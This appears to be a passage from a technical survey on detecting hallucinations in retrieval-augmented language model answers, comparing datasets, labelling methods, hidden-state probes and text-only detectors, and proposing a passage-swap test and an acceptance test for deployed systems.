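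For HalluRAG, Ridder and Schilling compared GPT-4o's labels with human labels on only 274 sentences, and the two agreed on all but six (97.8%). *LUMINA* (2025) nevertheless describes the dataset's labels as verified by humans. The dataset is also less varied than its size suggests, because the same 1,080 prompts were given to 11 versions of three models, most of them compressed copies.

*RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) describes a successor called RAGognize, with 18,492 answers from four Llama and Mistral models. Each question has two prompts, which differ only in whether one passage contains the evidence. The other passages are on similar topics. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled every token. In a check the researchers call preliminary, one person reviewed 100 answers, which gave an F1 of 95.4%.

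HaluEval's question-answering part is the easiest set to build and the least realistic. It has 10,000 questions with short Wikipedia passages, each with a correct answer and a wrong one written by ChatGPT. The second answer is labeled wrong because ChatGPT was instructed to make it wrong, so if ChatGPT wrote a correct answer instead, the label is wrong. Ridder and colleagues point out that models can answer some of the questions from memory, without using the passage.

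### Prompted errors and natural errors

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B separately on HaluEval, RAGTruth's questions and TRIVIA+, and tested each version on new answers from the set it was trained on. They also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge, with a fixed prompt and no training on any of the three sets.

| Test set | Hallucinations | Fine-tuned: F1 | Fine-tuned: AUROC | Judge: F1 | Judge: AUROC |
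|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Prompted | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.825 | 0.815 |
| RAGTruth (questions) | Natural | 0.671 | 0.871 | 0.617 | 0.825 |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 0.663 | 0.777 | 0.694 | 0.766 |

F1 exaggerates the gap between HaluEval and the other two datasets, because half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinated, compared with about a third of the answers in the others. But the AUROC also falls, from 0.999 on HaluEval to 0.871 and 0.777 on the other two.

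The judge's AUROC was slightly lower on HaluEval than on RAGTruth, so prompted errors are not simply more blatant than natural ones. They are easy to detect for a model that has trained on other prompted errors, probably because it learns how ChatGPT writes when asked for a wrong answer. The large difference in length between HaluEval's correct and wrong answers would be enough on its own to tell them apart. A probe also trains on labelled examples, so a high score on HaluEval is poor evidence that it will detect natural errors.

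### Labelling the generator's own answers

An observer probe can use human-labelled answers from older models. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), for example, describes an observer probe designed to work on text from any source. But a probe on the generator reads the hidden states that the model computes while writing. If the evaluator gives the generator a RAGTruth answer by GPT-4, the hidden states show how the generator processes text that it might never have written.

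Chen and colleagues tested ReDeEP, a detector that uses a Llama-2 model's attention and the changes between its layers, on that model's own RAGTruth answers and on answers by all six models in the dataset. With the 13B model, the AUROC was 0.798 on its own answers and 0.727 on the larger set. With the 7B model, it was 0.747 and 0.737. The comparison is rough because the larger set also mixes generators with different hallucination rates, which alone can change a pooled AUROC.

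In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) built a detector that uses the generator's internal states, so they needed labels for the generator's own output, and they used a judge model to produce them. They had Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B write long reports from up to 15 documents, with one citation per sentence. A citation counts as hallucinated if the cited document doesn't support the sentence, even if another document in the prompt does. Under the TRIVIA+ guidelines, annotators instead ignore wrong reference numbers.

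Their detector reads the model's internal state at the citation number, such as the "1" in "[Source: 1]". It combines four measurements:

- how similar the number's hidden state is to those of the source text that the model attends to
- how much attention goes to the first token of the input
- how much each feed-forward layer, which is thought to supply stored knowledge, changes the hidden state
- whether that change points in the same direction as the change made by attention

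The researchers report improvements in AUROC of up to 37.5% over earlier detectors, measured against the judge's labels.

Dassen and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B as the judge and asked it only narrow questions about whether a document supports a statement, rather than whether a report contained hallucinations. This design suits long reports because the judge can't overlook a sentence it is asked about. Running the judge at different temperatures, which vary the randomness of its output, changed fewer than 1.5% of the labels, but this check can't detect mistakes that the judge makes every time.

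Two people then checked 100 randomly chosen judgments, 50 for each generator. The judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Its average kappa with them was 0.68 (0.64 for the 8B model and 0.71 for the 3B model), and their kappa with each other was 0.71. But with only 50 judgments per generator, the judge's kappa for each one is uncertain by 0.2 to 0.3 in either direction. A kappa of 0.68 would limit a perfect detector to an AUROC of about 0.84 by the earlier formula, which assumes independent errors. That assumption is doubtful here because the judge and both generators belong to the same model family.

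The test set is also small. The 8B model produced only 107 hallucinated citations and the 3B model 93, and the researchers had to divide these between training and testing.

### A recipe for one's own system

1. Draw queries at random from real use and run them through the whole system, including the search step. Keep the queries for which the search fails.
2. Store the exact prompt for every answer, with its template, the passages in order and their dates, together with the model version and the answer's tokens.
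3. Split the answer into sentences and have the judge label each one as supported, contradicted, not mentioned, supplementary or a refusal. For a supported or contradicted sentence, require a quotation from the passages, and check by program that the quotation is really there.
4. Give the whole answer the strictest label of any of its sentences.
5. Have people audit a random sample of answers within each judge verdict and each range of context length.

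Real queries matter because the hallucination rate depends heavily on the questions. In TRIVIA+, it is 14% for questions about COVID research and 50% for questions from DROP, which require reasoning over a paragraph. A team that wants more positives can sample more from the difficult tasks, as long as it keeps the sampling weights.

The prompt template also affects the hallucination rate. In HalluRAG, Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 31% of sentences with one template and in 16% to 18% with the other two. A passage's date matters when it contains words such as "today". In an example from the TRIVIA+ guidelines, an answer gives a share price for 8 August. The passage gives the same price for "today", but its timestamp is 1 August, so the answer contradicts it.

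Chen and colleagues illustrate the strictest-label rule with a three-sentence answer about the Battle of Gettysburg. The passage supports the dates and the description of the battle as a turning point. It also mentions that the battle had the most casualties of the war, but it doesn't include the answer's figure of "over 50,000". The sentence with that figure is labeled "Not Mentioned", so the whole answer is unfaithful. The answer would pass if it were judged on factual correctness, because the figure is right.

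If an answer is labeled as hallucinated whenever the judge flags any of its sentences, the judge's mistakes accumulate. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of supported sentences, independently of each other, will flag about 18% of fully supported ten-sentence answers. An evaluator who plans to report an answer-level AUROC therefore has to compute the judge's error rates on whole answers as well as on sentences.

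Long contexts need their own audit because an annotator can confirm that a sentence is supported by finding one passage, but has to read the whole context to confirm "Not Mentioned". Chen and colleagues found that every detector had a lower F1 on TRIVIA+ contexts above 5,000 characters than on those below 1,000. The judge's F1 fell from 0.712 to 0.621, and the fine-tuned Mistral-7B's from 0.725 to 0.504.

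Part of the drop comes from lower prevalence, since 27.8% of the answers with long contexts are hallucinated, compared with 40.0% of those with short ones. If recall and the false-positive rate had stayed the same, the judge's F1 would have been about 0.62 on long contexts and the fine-tuned model's about 0.64. By this rough calculation, the judge did as well on long contexts as on short ones, but the fine-tuned model became less accurate. This may be partly because the researchers had dropped the longest 16% of its training examples.

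The evaluator should also check that no component cuts off long prompts, because a judge that never receives the relevant passage will label a supported sentence "not mentioned". With ReDeEP, 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ test answers needed more memory than the GPU had, so Chen and colleagues gave them a score of 0.5. An evaluator who assigns a default score like this should report how many answers received it.

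### The passage-swap test

A probe can score well on such a test set without using the passages, for example by recognising difficult questions or long answers. To check for this, the evaluator changes only the passage and runs the same question and answer through the model again. For the answer "1889", the results should be as follows.

| Passage | Faithfulness label | Score from a faithfulness probe |
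|---|---|---|
| Original, with the date 1889 | Not hallucinated | Low |
| Reworded, with the same date | Not hallucinated | Stays low |
| Date changed to 1899 | Hallucinated | Rises |
| Sentence with the date removed | Hallucinated | Rises |
| A passage about another tower | Hallucinated | Rises |

"1889" is factually correct in every row, so a probe of factual correctness should always give it a low score. The test therefore also shows which criterion a probe measures. The evaluator should have the judge relabel every version. If the judge still accepts "1889" after the date is removed, it is using what it learned in training, and its faithfulness labels can't be trusted for facts covered by that training.

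A simple summary is the share of answers that score higher with the altered passage than with the original, counting ties as one half. Any probe that uses only the question and the answer gets exactly 50%. A test with 100 answers is enough to distinguish a result of 80% from 50%.

Yu, Xing and Han (2026) ran a similar experiment in *LatentAudit*. Their detector averages the generator's hidden states over the most distinctive words of the answer, measures the distance between this average and a vector that represents the passage, and flags the answer if the distance is too large. The researchers took 400 supported examples from each of two question sets and made four versions of each example. They published the distances for one medical answer, "Yes, the therapy reduces mortality", with a cut-off of about 5.4.

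| Passage | Distance |
|---|---|
| The therapy significantly reduced mortality | 3.2 |
| The therapy had no effect on mortality | 7.8 |
| Patients were treated with placebo | 8.5 |
| The therapy was evaluated in 100 patients | 5.9 |

The distance rises each time the support disappears. It rises least in the last row, where the passage is on the right topic but lacks the finding. Yu and colleagues call the flag in that row a false positive, but it is correct if the test is faithfulness to the passage, because the passage contains nothing about mortality. Partial evidence was also the hardest case on HotpotQA, whose questions need two documents. With Llama-3-8B, the AUROC was 0.99 for telling supported answers from contradicted ones, but 0.86 when the researchers had removed one of the two documents.

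These results are weaker evidence about ordinary probes than they seem, because the distance is calculated partly from the passage's vector. It would change with the passage even if the hidden states didn't, whereas a linear probe gets information about the passage only through the hidden states. Yu and colleagues also set the labels by construction and don't report checking that the new passages failed to support the answers. In the main text, they describe making the contradicted examples by changing the passage, but in the appendix they describe changing a name in the answer. If they changed the answer, the detector could have been reacting to that. They also didn't include reworded passages that still support the answer, so some of the increase could be a reaction to any change in the passage.

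HalluRAG and RAGognize pair prompts that include the evidence with prompts that omit it, but the generator writes a new answer to each prompt, so the answer changes along with the passage. Neither set can replace a test that swaps the passage while keeping the answer fixed.

Writing the altered passages takes little work. *COFFEQA* (2026) includes a prompt that has a language model rewrite a passage to support a different answer and leave everything else unchanged. A person should check a sample of the results, because a rewrite that changes a date but misses one mention of it contradicts itself.

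Even a probe that passes this test may do worse on natural errors. The model would probably not have written the answer with the date changed to 1899, and its hidden states may reflect how unlikely that text is. That signal may be missing when the model produces the wrong words itself. Failing the test shows that a probe is not measuring faithfulness, but a probe that passes still needs a good AUROC on the generator's natural answers.

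## What probes achieve on retrieval-augmented answers

The most thoroughly tested probe has an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.92 against RAGTruth's human labels, depending on which model wrote the answers. Averaging its score with that of a text-only detector raises the AUROC on the whole test set from 0.894 to 0.924. Most detectors do much worse on a dataset they weren't trained on, so a published AUROC is a poor predictor of performance on a new system.

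### How the Grounding Probe works

Rathmayr and colleagues call their observer-based detector the Grounding Probe. It scores an answer in four steps:

1. Join the retrieved passages, the question and the finished answer into one text, in that order, and run it through the observer once.
2. Average the hidden states of the answer's tokens at a layer near the middle of the observer.
3. Rescale each number by its mean and standard deviation in the training set, then reduce the vector to 512 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the training answers vary most.
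4. Apply logistic regression.

Step 2 leaves out the passage tokens because a faithful and a hallucinated answer to the same question share them. The hidden states at the answer tokens can still carry information about the passages, since each one depends on all the text before it.

Training each observer on 15,090 human-labelled answers took 14 to 50 minutes on a data-centre GPU. On 2,700 test answers, the smallest observer (3 billion parameters) did nearly as well as the largest (14 billion), with an AUROC of 0.879 compared with 0.894.

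Averaging over the answer's tokens beat using a single token by at least 0.07 AUROC in all 28 combinations of observer and layer. Using the final layer instead of a middle one lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.08. Reducing the vectors to 512 numbers prevents overfitting, but so does a well-chosen penalty on the weights. With a tuned penalty, the full vectors reached an AUROC of 0.886 to 0.900. The researchers had decided in advance to change their method only for a gain above 0.015, so they kept the reduction, which needs no tuning.

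In the comparison of tokens, a probe on the last token before the answer had an AUROC of only 0.52. This is oddly low, although the researchers expected it because the observer had not yet processed the answer. The token's hidden state should encode whether the task is a question, a summary or a business record, and the tasks' hallucination rates in the test set range from 17.8% to 64.3%. With these rates, a score based only on the task would have an AUROC of about 0.73. Perhaps most of the 5,000 training answers used in the comparison came from one task, in which case the evidence for averaging and for middle layers also comes mainly from that task.

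### How much of the 0.894 survives closer checks

The table splits the test set by generator, with 450 answers from each. It shows the larger version of LettuceDetect, a text-only model fine-tuned on RAGTruth to mark unsupported spans. The last column averages LettuceDetect's score with the probe's.

| Generator | Answers hallucinated | LettuceDetect | Grounding Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
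| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.767 | 0.811 | 0.872 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2% | 0.731 | 0.824 | 0.858 |
| Llama-2-70B | 38.0% | 0.873 | 0.865 | 0.904 |
| Llama-2-13B | 46.0% | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.934 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 0.820 | 0.842 | 0.875 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.8% | 0.882 | 0.886 | 0.931 |
| Average | | 0.826 | 0.857 | 0.896 |
| All answers pooled | 34.9% | 0.864 | 0.894 | 0.924 |

The probe's average AUROC over generators is 0.037 below its pooled AUROC, because a score can raise pooled AUROC by identifying which generator wrote the answer. The hallucination rates in the table imply that a score based only on the generator's identity would reach a pooled AUROC of 0.72. Averaging over the three tasks instead of the generators gives a similar AUROC for the probe, 0.859. An average over all 18 combinations of generator and task would remove both effects and would probably be lower still, but Rathmayr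 and colleagues do not report one.

Their other checks made less difference. Comparing only answers of similar length lowered the pooled AUROC by 0.013. The researchers had scored about 944 configurations on the test set, which could have inflated the best result. They estimated this inflation at only 0.002 by repeatedly choosing the best combined detector on a random half of the test answers and scoring it on the other half.

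The mismatch in numeric precision described earlier can lower AUROC by more than any of these, up to 0.16. When the precision matched, a rerun on a different machine reproduced the AUROC to four decimal places.

### A generator the probe has never seen

All six generators also wrote training answers, so the table cannot show how well the probe would do on answers from a new generator. The researchers retrained the probe with one generator left out at a time and kept the number of training answers the same. The average AUROC on the omitted generators rose by 0.002 to 0.004.

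That test was too easy. All six models responded to every prompt, so the probe had still seen the omitted generator's test prompts in training, paired with other models' answers. When the researchers removed those prompts as well, AUROC changed by −0.003 on average, and by between −0.018 and +0.013 for individual generators. They conclude that a new generator lowers AUROC by at most about 0.02.

This bound applies to models like the six tested. Three of them are Llama-2 models, so when one is held out, the probe still trains on two closely related models. All six also date from 2023. The probe did worst on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo even though it had trained on their answers, perhaps because stronger models make subtler mistakes. The loss on a 2026 generator could therefore exceed 0.02.

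### Detectors based on other internal signals

Several detectors try to measure whether a model used the retrieved passages or its own stored knowledge. An early one, *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024), computes two scores inside the generator. The context score compares the hidden state of each answer token with those of the passage tokens that selected attention heads attend to most. The knowledge score measures how much selected feed-forward layers change the model's prediction of the next word. ReDeEP treats a low context score and a high knowledge score as signs of hallucination.

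Attention alone would be a weak signal. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o to check what Llama-2-7B had attended to in its hallucinated answers. In 77.5% of cases, Llama-2-7B had attended to the relevant part of the source but still produced something the source did not support. Attention weights also take up a lot of memory on long inputs, which is why ReDeEP failed on 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ answers.

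LUMINA also compares a model's use of the retrieved passages with its use of stored knowledge. Rathmayr and colleagues quote an AUROC of 0.857 for LUMINA on RAGTruth answers by GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Both models are closed, so LUMINA presumably took its measurements from another model.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe RAGLens, a detector that uses a sparse autoencoder. This network rewrites each hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. RAGLens takes each feature's highest value across the answer, keeps the features that best predict the human labels, and adds up a separately fitted curve for each. Some features are easy to interpret. One in Llama-3.1-8B responds to unsupported numbers and times, such as an age that does not appear in the passages.

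This makes the flags useful for revising answers. When Xiong and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B an explanation of which words looked unsupported and asked it to revise, human annotators found hallucinations in 25 of 45 answers, down from 32. They also applied RAGLens to answers by models other than the one whose hidden states it used. RAGLens was therefore an observer-based detector before the Grounding Probe, although Rathmayr and colleagues write that they know of none before theirs.

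*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) turns the passage-swap idea into a detector. It runs a separate open model over the answer twice, with and without the passages, and subtracts one set of hidden states from the other. The passages should change the hidden state of a supported word more coherently than that of an invented one. A supported word can also depend on the passages indirectly, through earlier words in the answer. CORTEX therefore computes a second vector, which subtracts the change that attention carries over from earlier tokens, and a small neural network scores each token from both vectors. It then smooths the scores of neighbouring tokens, since people usually mark whole phrases.

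RAGognizer, by Ridder and colleagues, trains the detector and the language model together. A small neural network scores tokens from a middle layer, while adapters change the model so that its hidden states separate supported from unsupported tokens more clearly. The training also changes what the model writes. On the RAGognize questions, Llama-2-7B's hallucination rate fell from 57.0% to 13.3%, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 5.6% to 3.6%. An operator has to choose the detector's cut-off after this training, because one chosen earlier would be based on a higher hallucination rate.

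*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) combines 18 kinds of measurement in an ensemble of classifiers. Most of the measurements, such as how much each attention head attends to the source, come from an observer, but one is the score of a separate text-only detector, so the result does not test internal signals alone. The best AUROCs on RAGTruth were between 0.81 and 0.84 for seven observers with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, so observer size mattered little here too.

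### Which scores can be compared

An AUROC for one generator or task should be compared only with others computed on the same answers. The table makes these comparisons for the Grounding Probe with its 14-billion-parameter observer. Human annotators assigned all the test labels. RAGTruth has no answers by Llama-3-8B, so Sun and colleagues had three annotators label that model's answers.

| Detector | Model it measures | Test answers | AUROC | Grounding Probe on those answers |
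|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | the generator | Llama-2-7B | 0.746 | 0.842 |
| ReDeEP | the generator | Llama-2-13B | 0.824 | 0.916 |
| ReDeEP | the generator | Llama-3-8B | 0.752 | not tested |
| RAGLens | the generator | Llama-2-7B | 0.841 | 0.842 |
| RAGLens | the generator | Llama-2-13B | 0.896 | 0.916 |
| LUMINA | presumably an observer | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, averaged | 0.857 | 0.818 |
| CORTEX | one of three observers | all six generators, questions only | 0.891 to 0.908 | 0.858 |
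| RAGognizer | a fine-tuned observer | all six generators, questions only | 0.874 | 0.858 |

Later papers quote an AUROC of 0.824 for ReDeEP, which is its result on Llama-2-13B, the easiest of its three generators. Singh and colleagues report gains of up to 0.103 over ReDeEP, but they compare their pooled AUROCs with the 0.733 that its token-level version scored on Llama-2-7B. On answers by Llama-2-13B, two of their best observers scored 0.833 and 0.843, only 0.01 to 0.02 above ReDeEP. Their test answers appear to be a random 15% of RAGTruth's training set, and the paper does not mention keeping answers to the same prompt together, so some prompts may be in both their training and test sets. The table omits their results because of the uneven comparison and this possible overlap.

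Comparing RAGLens with the Grounding Probe comes closest to testing whether a detector needs the generator's own hidden states. RAGLens uses them but does no better on either Llama-2 model than the Grounding Probe, which uses an observer model's hidden states. This suggests that using an observer sacrifices little accuracy. But the observer is newer than both generators, the two detectors use different classifiers, and a gap of 0.02 on 450 answers is within sampling error. A fairer test would train the same linear probe on the generator's and the observer's hidden states, which Rathmayr and colleagues did not do.

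Scores from different papers may not be comparable, even on the same answers. Rathmayr and colleagues measured 0.855 for the larger LettuceDetect on RAGTruth's questions, while Ridder and colleagues measured 0.919. Both used the highest token score as the answer's score, and neither paper explains the difference. This difference is larger than CORTEX's lead over the Grounding Probe, which makes that lead uncertain.

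Comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons across papers. Furumai and colleagues ran RAGLens and CORTEX on the same three observers. The results for whole answers were close. RAGLens scored 0.881 to 0.901, and CORTEX scored higher on two of the three observers. CORTEX was clearly better for single tokens, scoring 0.924 to 0.937 compared with 0.888 to 0.908 for RAGLens. CORTEX's extra forward pass is therefore more useful for highlighting unsupported words than for flagging whole answers.

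### Moving to another dataset

The Grounding Probe transferred unevenly from RAGTruth to HaluEval. Across the four observers, the AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 on questions, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. AUROC on summaries fell by 0.10 to 0.17 even though RAGTruth contains summaries, while it contains no dialogue. The high score on questions is weak evidence of transfer, because answer length alone gives an AUROC of about 0.93 on that task.

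Xiong and colleagues found that detectors can transfer between datasets in only one direction. With Llama-2-7B, RAGLens scored 0.802 on AggreFact, a set of summaries, after training on RAGTruth, but only 0.533 on RAGTruth after training on AggreFact. The researchers think the difference arises because RAGTruth covers several tasks. Within RAGTruth, a detector trained on summaries scored 0.825 on questions, but one trained on business records scored only 0.539 on summaries. Rathmayr and colleagues report that Ridder and Schilling's classifiers also lost accuracy sharply between datasets.

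Text-only detectors have the same problem. Ridder and colleagues tested several detectors on questions from four datasets. The table gives AUROCs for whole answers, and an asterisk marks a detector trained on the dataset it was tested on. MiniCheck is a general-purpose model for checking claims against a document. HDM-Bench is another set of natural hallucinations.

| Detector | RAGTruth | RAGognize | HaluEval | HDM-Bench |
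|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGognizer | 0.874 | 0.949* | 0.904 | 0.727 |
| LoRA probe by Obeso and colleagues | 0.781 | 0.833 | 0.949 | 0.763 |
| LettuceDetect, larger version | 0.919* | 0.658 | 0.770 | 0.609 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.631 | 0.835 | 0.814 | 0.717 |

LettuceDetect is the best of the four on RAGTruth, the dataset it was trained on, and the worst on the other three datasets. Part of its lead on RAGTruth may come from learning that dataset's labelling rules, such as counting it as a hallucination when the model reports an empty field as "no". A team with different rules would not benefit from this. Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for their probe, since its training and test labels follow the same rules.

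RAGognizer's score of 0.874 on RAGTruth is the most encouraging transfer result. RAGognizer was trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash but tested on different answers labeled by people, so mistakes it shares with Gemini cannot have raised its score.

The LoRA probe was trained for factual correctness, which may explain its lower scores on RAGTruth and RAGognize. Ridder and colleagues also tested it on ConflictQA, where some passages contradict what the model learned in training. Its AUROC was 0.974 when the passage agreed with that knowledge and 0.851 when it did not. The AUROC of RAGognizer, which was trained for faithfulness, fell less, from 0.961 to 0.938.

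A large training set does not make up for labels based on the wrong criterion. Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes on up to 428,619 question-answering examples that had no passages and were labelled by word overlap with a reference answer. These probes scored 0.642 to 0.723 on RAGTruth. They differed in other ways too, such as using full-width vectors, but still scored at least 0.08 lower than full-width probes trained on the 15,090 human-labelled answers.

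### When a text-only detector or a judge is the better choice

A probe that needs an observer loses much of its speed advantage. The larger LettuceDetect, a 396-million-parameter model that marks unsupported words, takes 81 milliseconds per answer, about as long as a small observer. Its F1 at a cut-off of 0.5 was 0.792, compared with 0.763 for the best Grounding Probe. LettuceDetect was also slightly better on text written from business records, but the probe was much better on summaries (0.838 compared with 0.746).

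On unfamiliar data, a general-purpose checker may be safer than either. MiniCheck-7B had the highest overall AUROC on ConflictQA, 0.917 compared with 0.893 for RAGognizer. Singh and colleagues tested their ensembles on LLM-AggreFact, which they had kept out of training, and reached balanced accuracies of 67% to 70%, compared with 75% for a smaller version of MiniCheck. The ensembles were trained on sources cut to 1,200 characters, while the test sources averaged about 3,000, so longer training inputs might narrow the gap. But MiniCheck did poorly on RAGTruth, so a general-purpose checker also needs to be tested on the data it will be used to check.

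The evidence against judges is weaker than the Grounding Probe's results suggest. Prompting the observers directly gave at most 0.728, but this was with a single untuned prompt on fairly small models. Xiong and colleagues asked Llama-2-13B whether its own RAGTruth answers were true and used the probability of "True" as the score. They report 0.850, which is higher than ReDeEP's result on the same model. Sun and colleagues got 0.800 with the same method, so the result depends on the details.

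A strong judge model is a more realistic competitor to the probes. Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.825 on RAGTruth's questions without training on the dataset, while the Grounding Probes reached 0.858 to 0.870. A newer judge could close that gap, but Rathmayr and colleagues did not test one. A judge would be simpler to run for a system that produces few answers and whose users can wait. It needs no training set, it can quote the passage behind its verdict, and the operator can change its criterion by editing the prompt.

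### Combining a probe with a text-only detector

The combined detector in the first table uses a weighted average:

combined score = 0.45 × LettuceDetect's highest token score + 0.55 × the probe's score.

The combination of the probe and LettuceDetect reached an AUROC of 0.924 on the whole test set, 0.060 above LettuceDetect alone (95% interval 0.050 to 0.070). It beat both components on every generator. This gain is plausible if the two make different mistakes. A text-only model can miss a fluent paraphrase of something the source never stated, while averaging the probe's scores over all tokens dilutes the signal from a single wrong number. Equal weights gave almost the same AUROC, so an operator doesn't need extra labels to tune the weights.

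Rathmayr and colleagues also tried using the probe only where LettuceDetect was unsure, which would save time. This raised AUROC by 0.019 to 0.029 over LettuceDetect, but lowered the best achievable F1 by 0.026 to 0.042. The final scores came from two detectors with different scales, so no single cut-off suited both.

With the smallest observer, the combination scored 0.915. Running that observer and LettuceDetect one after the other takes about 140 milliseconds, compared with about 280 for the largest observer. Both components were trained on RAGTruth, which is also the only dataset on which the combination was tested. LettuceDetect's losses on other datasets make it doubtful that the full gain of 0.060 would carry over to them.

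### An acceptance test for a deployed system

These results suggest testing the complete detector on the operator's own answers before launch. The operator should write down the pass marks before seeing any scores, as Rathmayr and colleagues did with their margin of 0.015. The marks below are examples for a system that warns users but does not block answers. They assume the prevalence and judge error rates of the worked audit.

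| Check | Answers and human labels | Example pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 670 recent answers, half of them flagged by the judge, all labelled by people | The 95% interval for the weighted human AUROC lies above 0.80 |
| Cut-off | The same 670, with the cut-off chosen on 300 others | At least 60% of hallucinated answers flagged, and at most 10% of supported ones |
| Alternatives | The same 670, scored by a text-only detector and a prompted judge | Neither beats the probe in a paired comparison, unless it is too slow or expensive |
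| Weak spots | Each task and the longest quarter of contexts, with at least 40 hallucinated answers in each | No AUROC below 0.70 |
| Use of passages | 100 supported answers with the evidence removed from the passages | The score rises for at least 90 |
| Software | 200 stored answers, rescored on the production system | No score changes by more than 0.01 |

The 670 answers should use questions and documents that appear in neither the training set nor the 300 answers used to set the cut-off. With 670 answers, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.85 has about an 80% chance of passing the ranking check. About 300 of the answers would be hallucinated, so a measured recall of 72% would have a confidence interval of roughly 67% to 77%, or slightly wider if the answers are weighted.

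Long contexts need a separate check because RAGTruth's longest test input fills only about two thirds of the Grounding Probe's 4,096-token limit. The probe's input template puts the answer last, and the software cuts long inputs from the end. If an input exceeds the limit, the software could remove part of the answer and score the rest without warning.

If the probe passes the ranking check but fails at the cut-off, recalibrating it on more labelled answers may be enough. If it fails on only one task, the operator can use a judge for that task and keep the probe for the rest. When changing generators, the operator needs new human labels to repeat both checks, ideally on answers the new generator has written to real queries before it replaces the old one.
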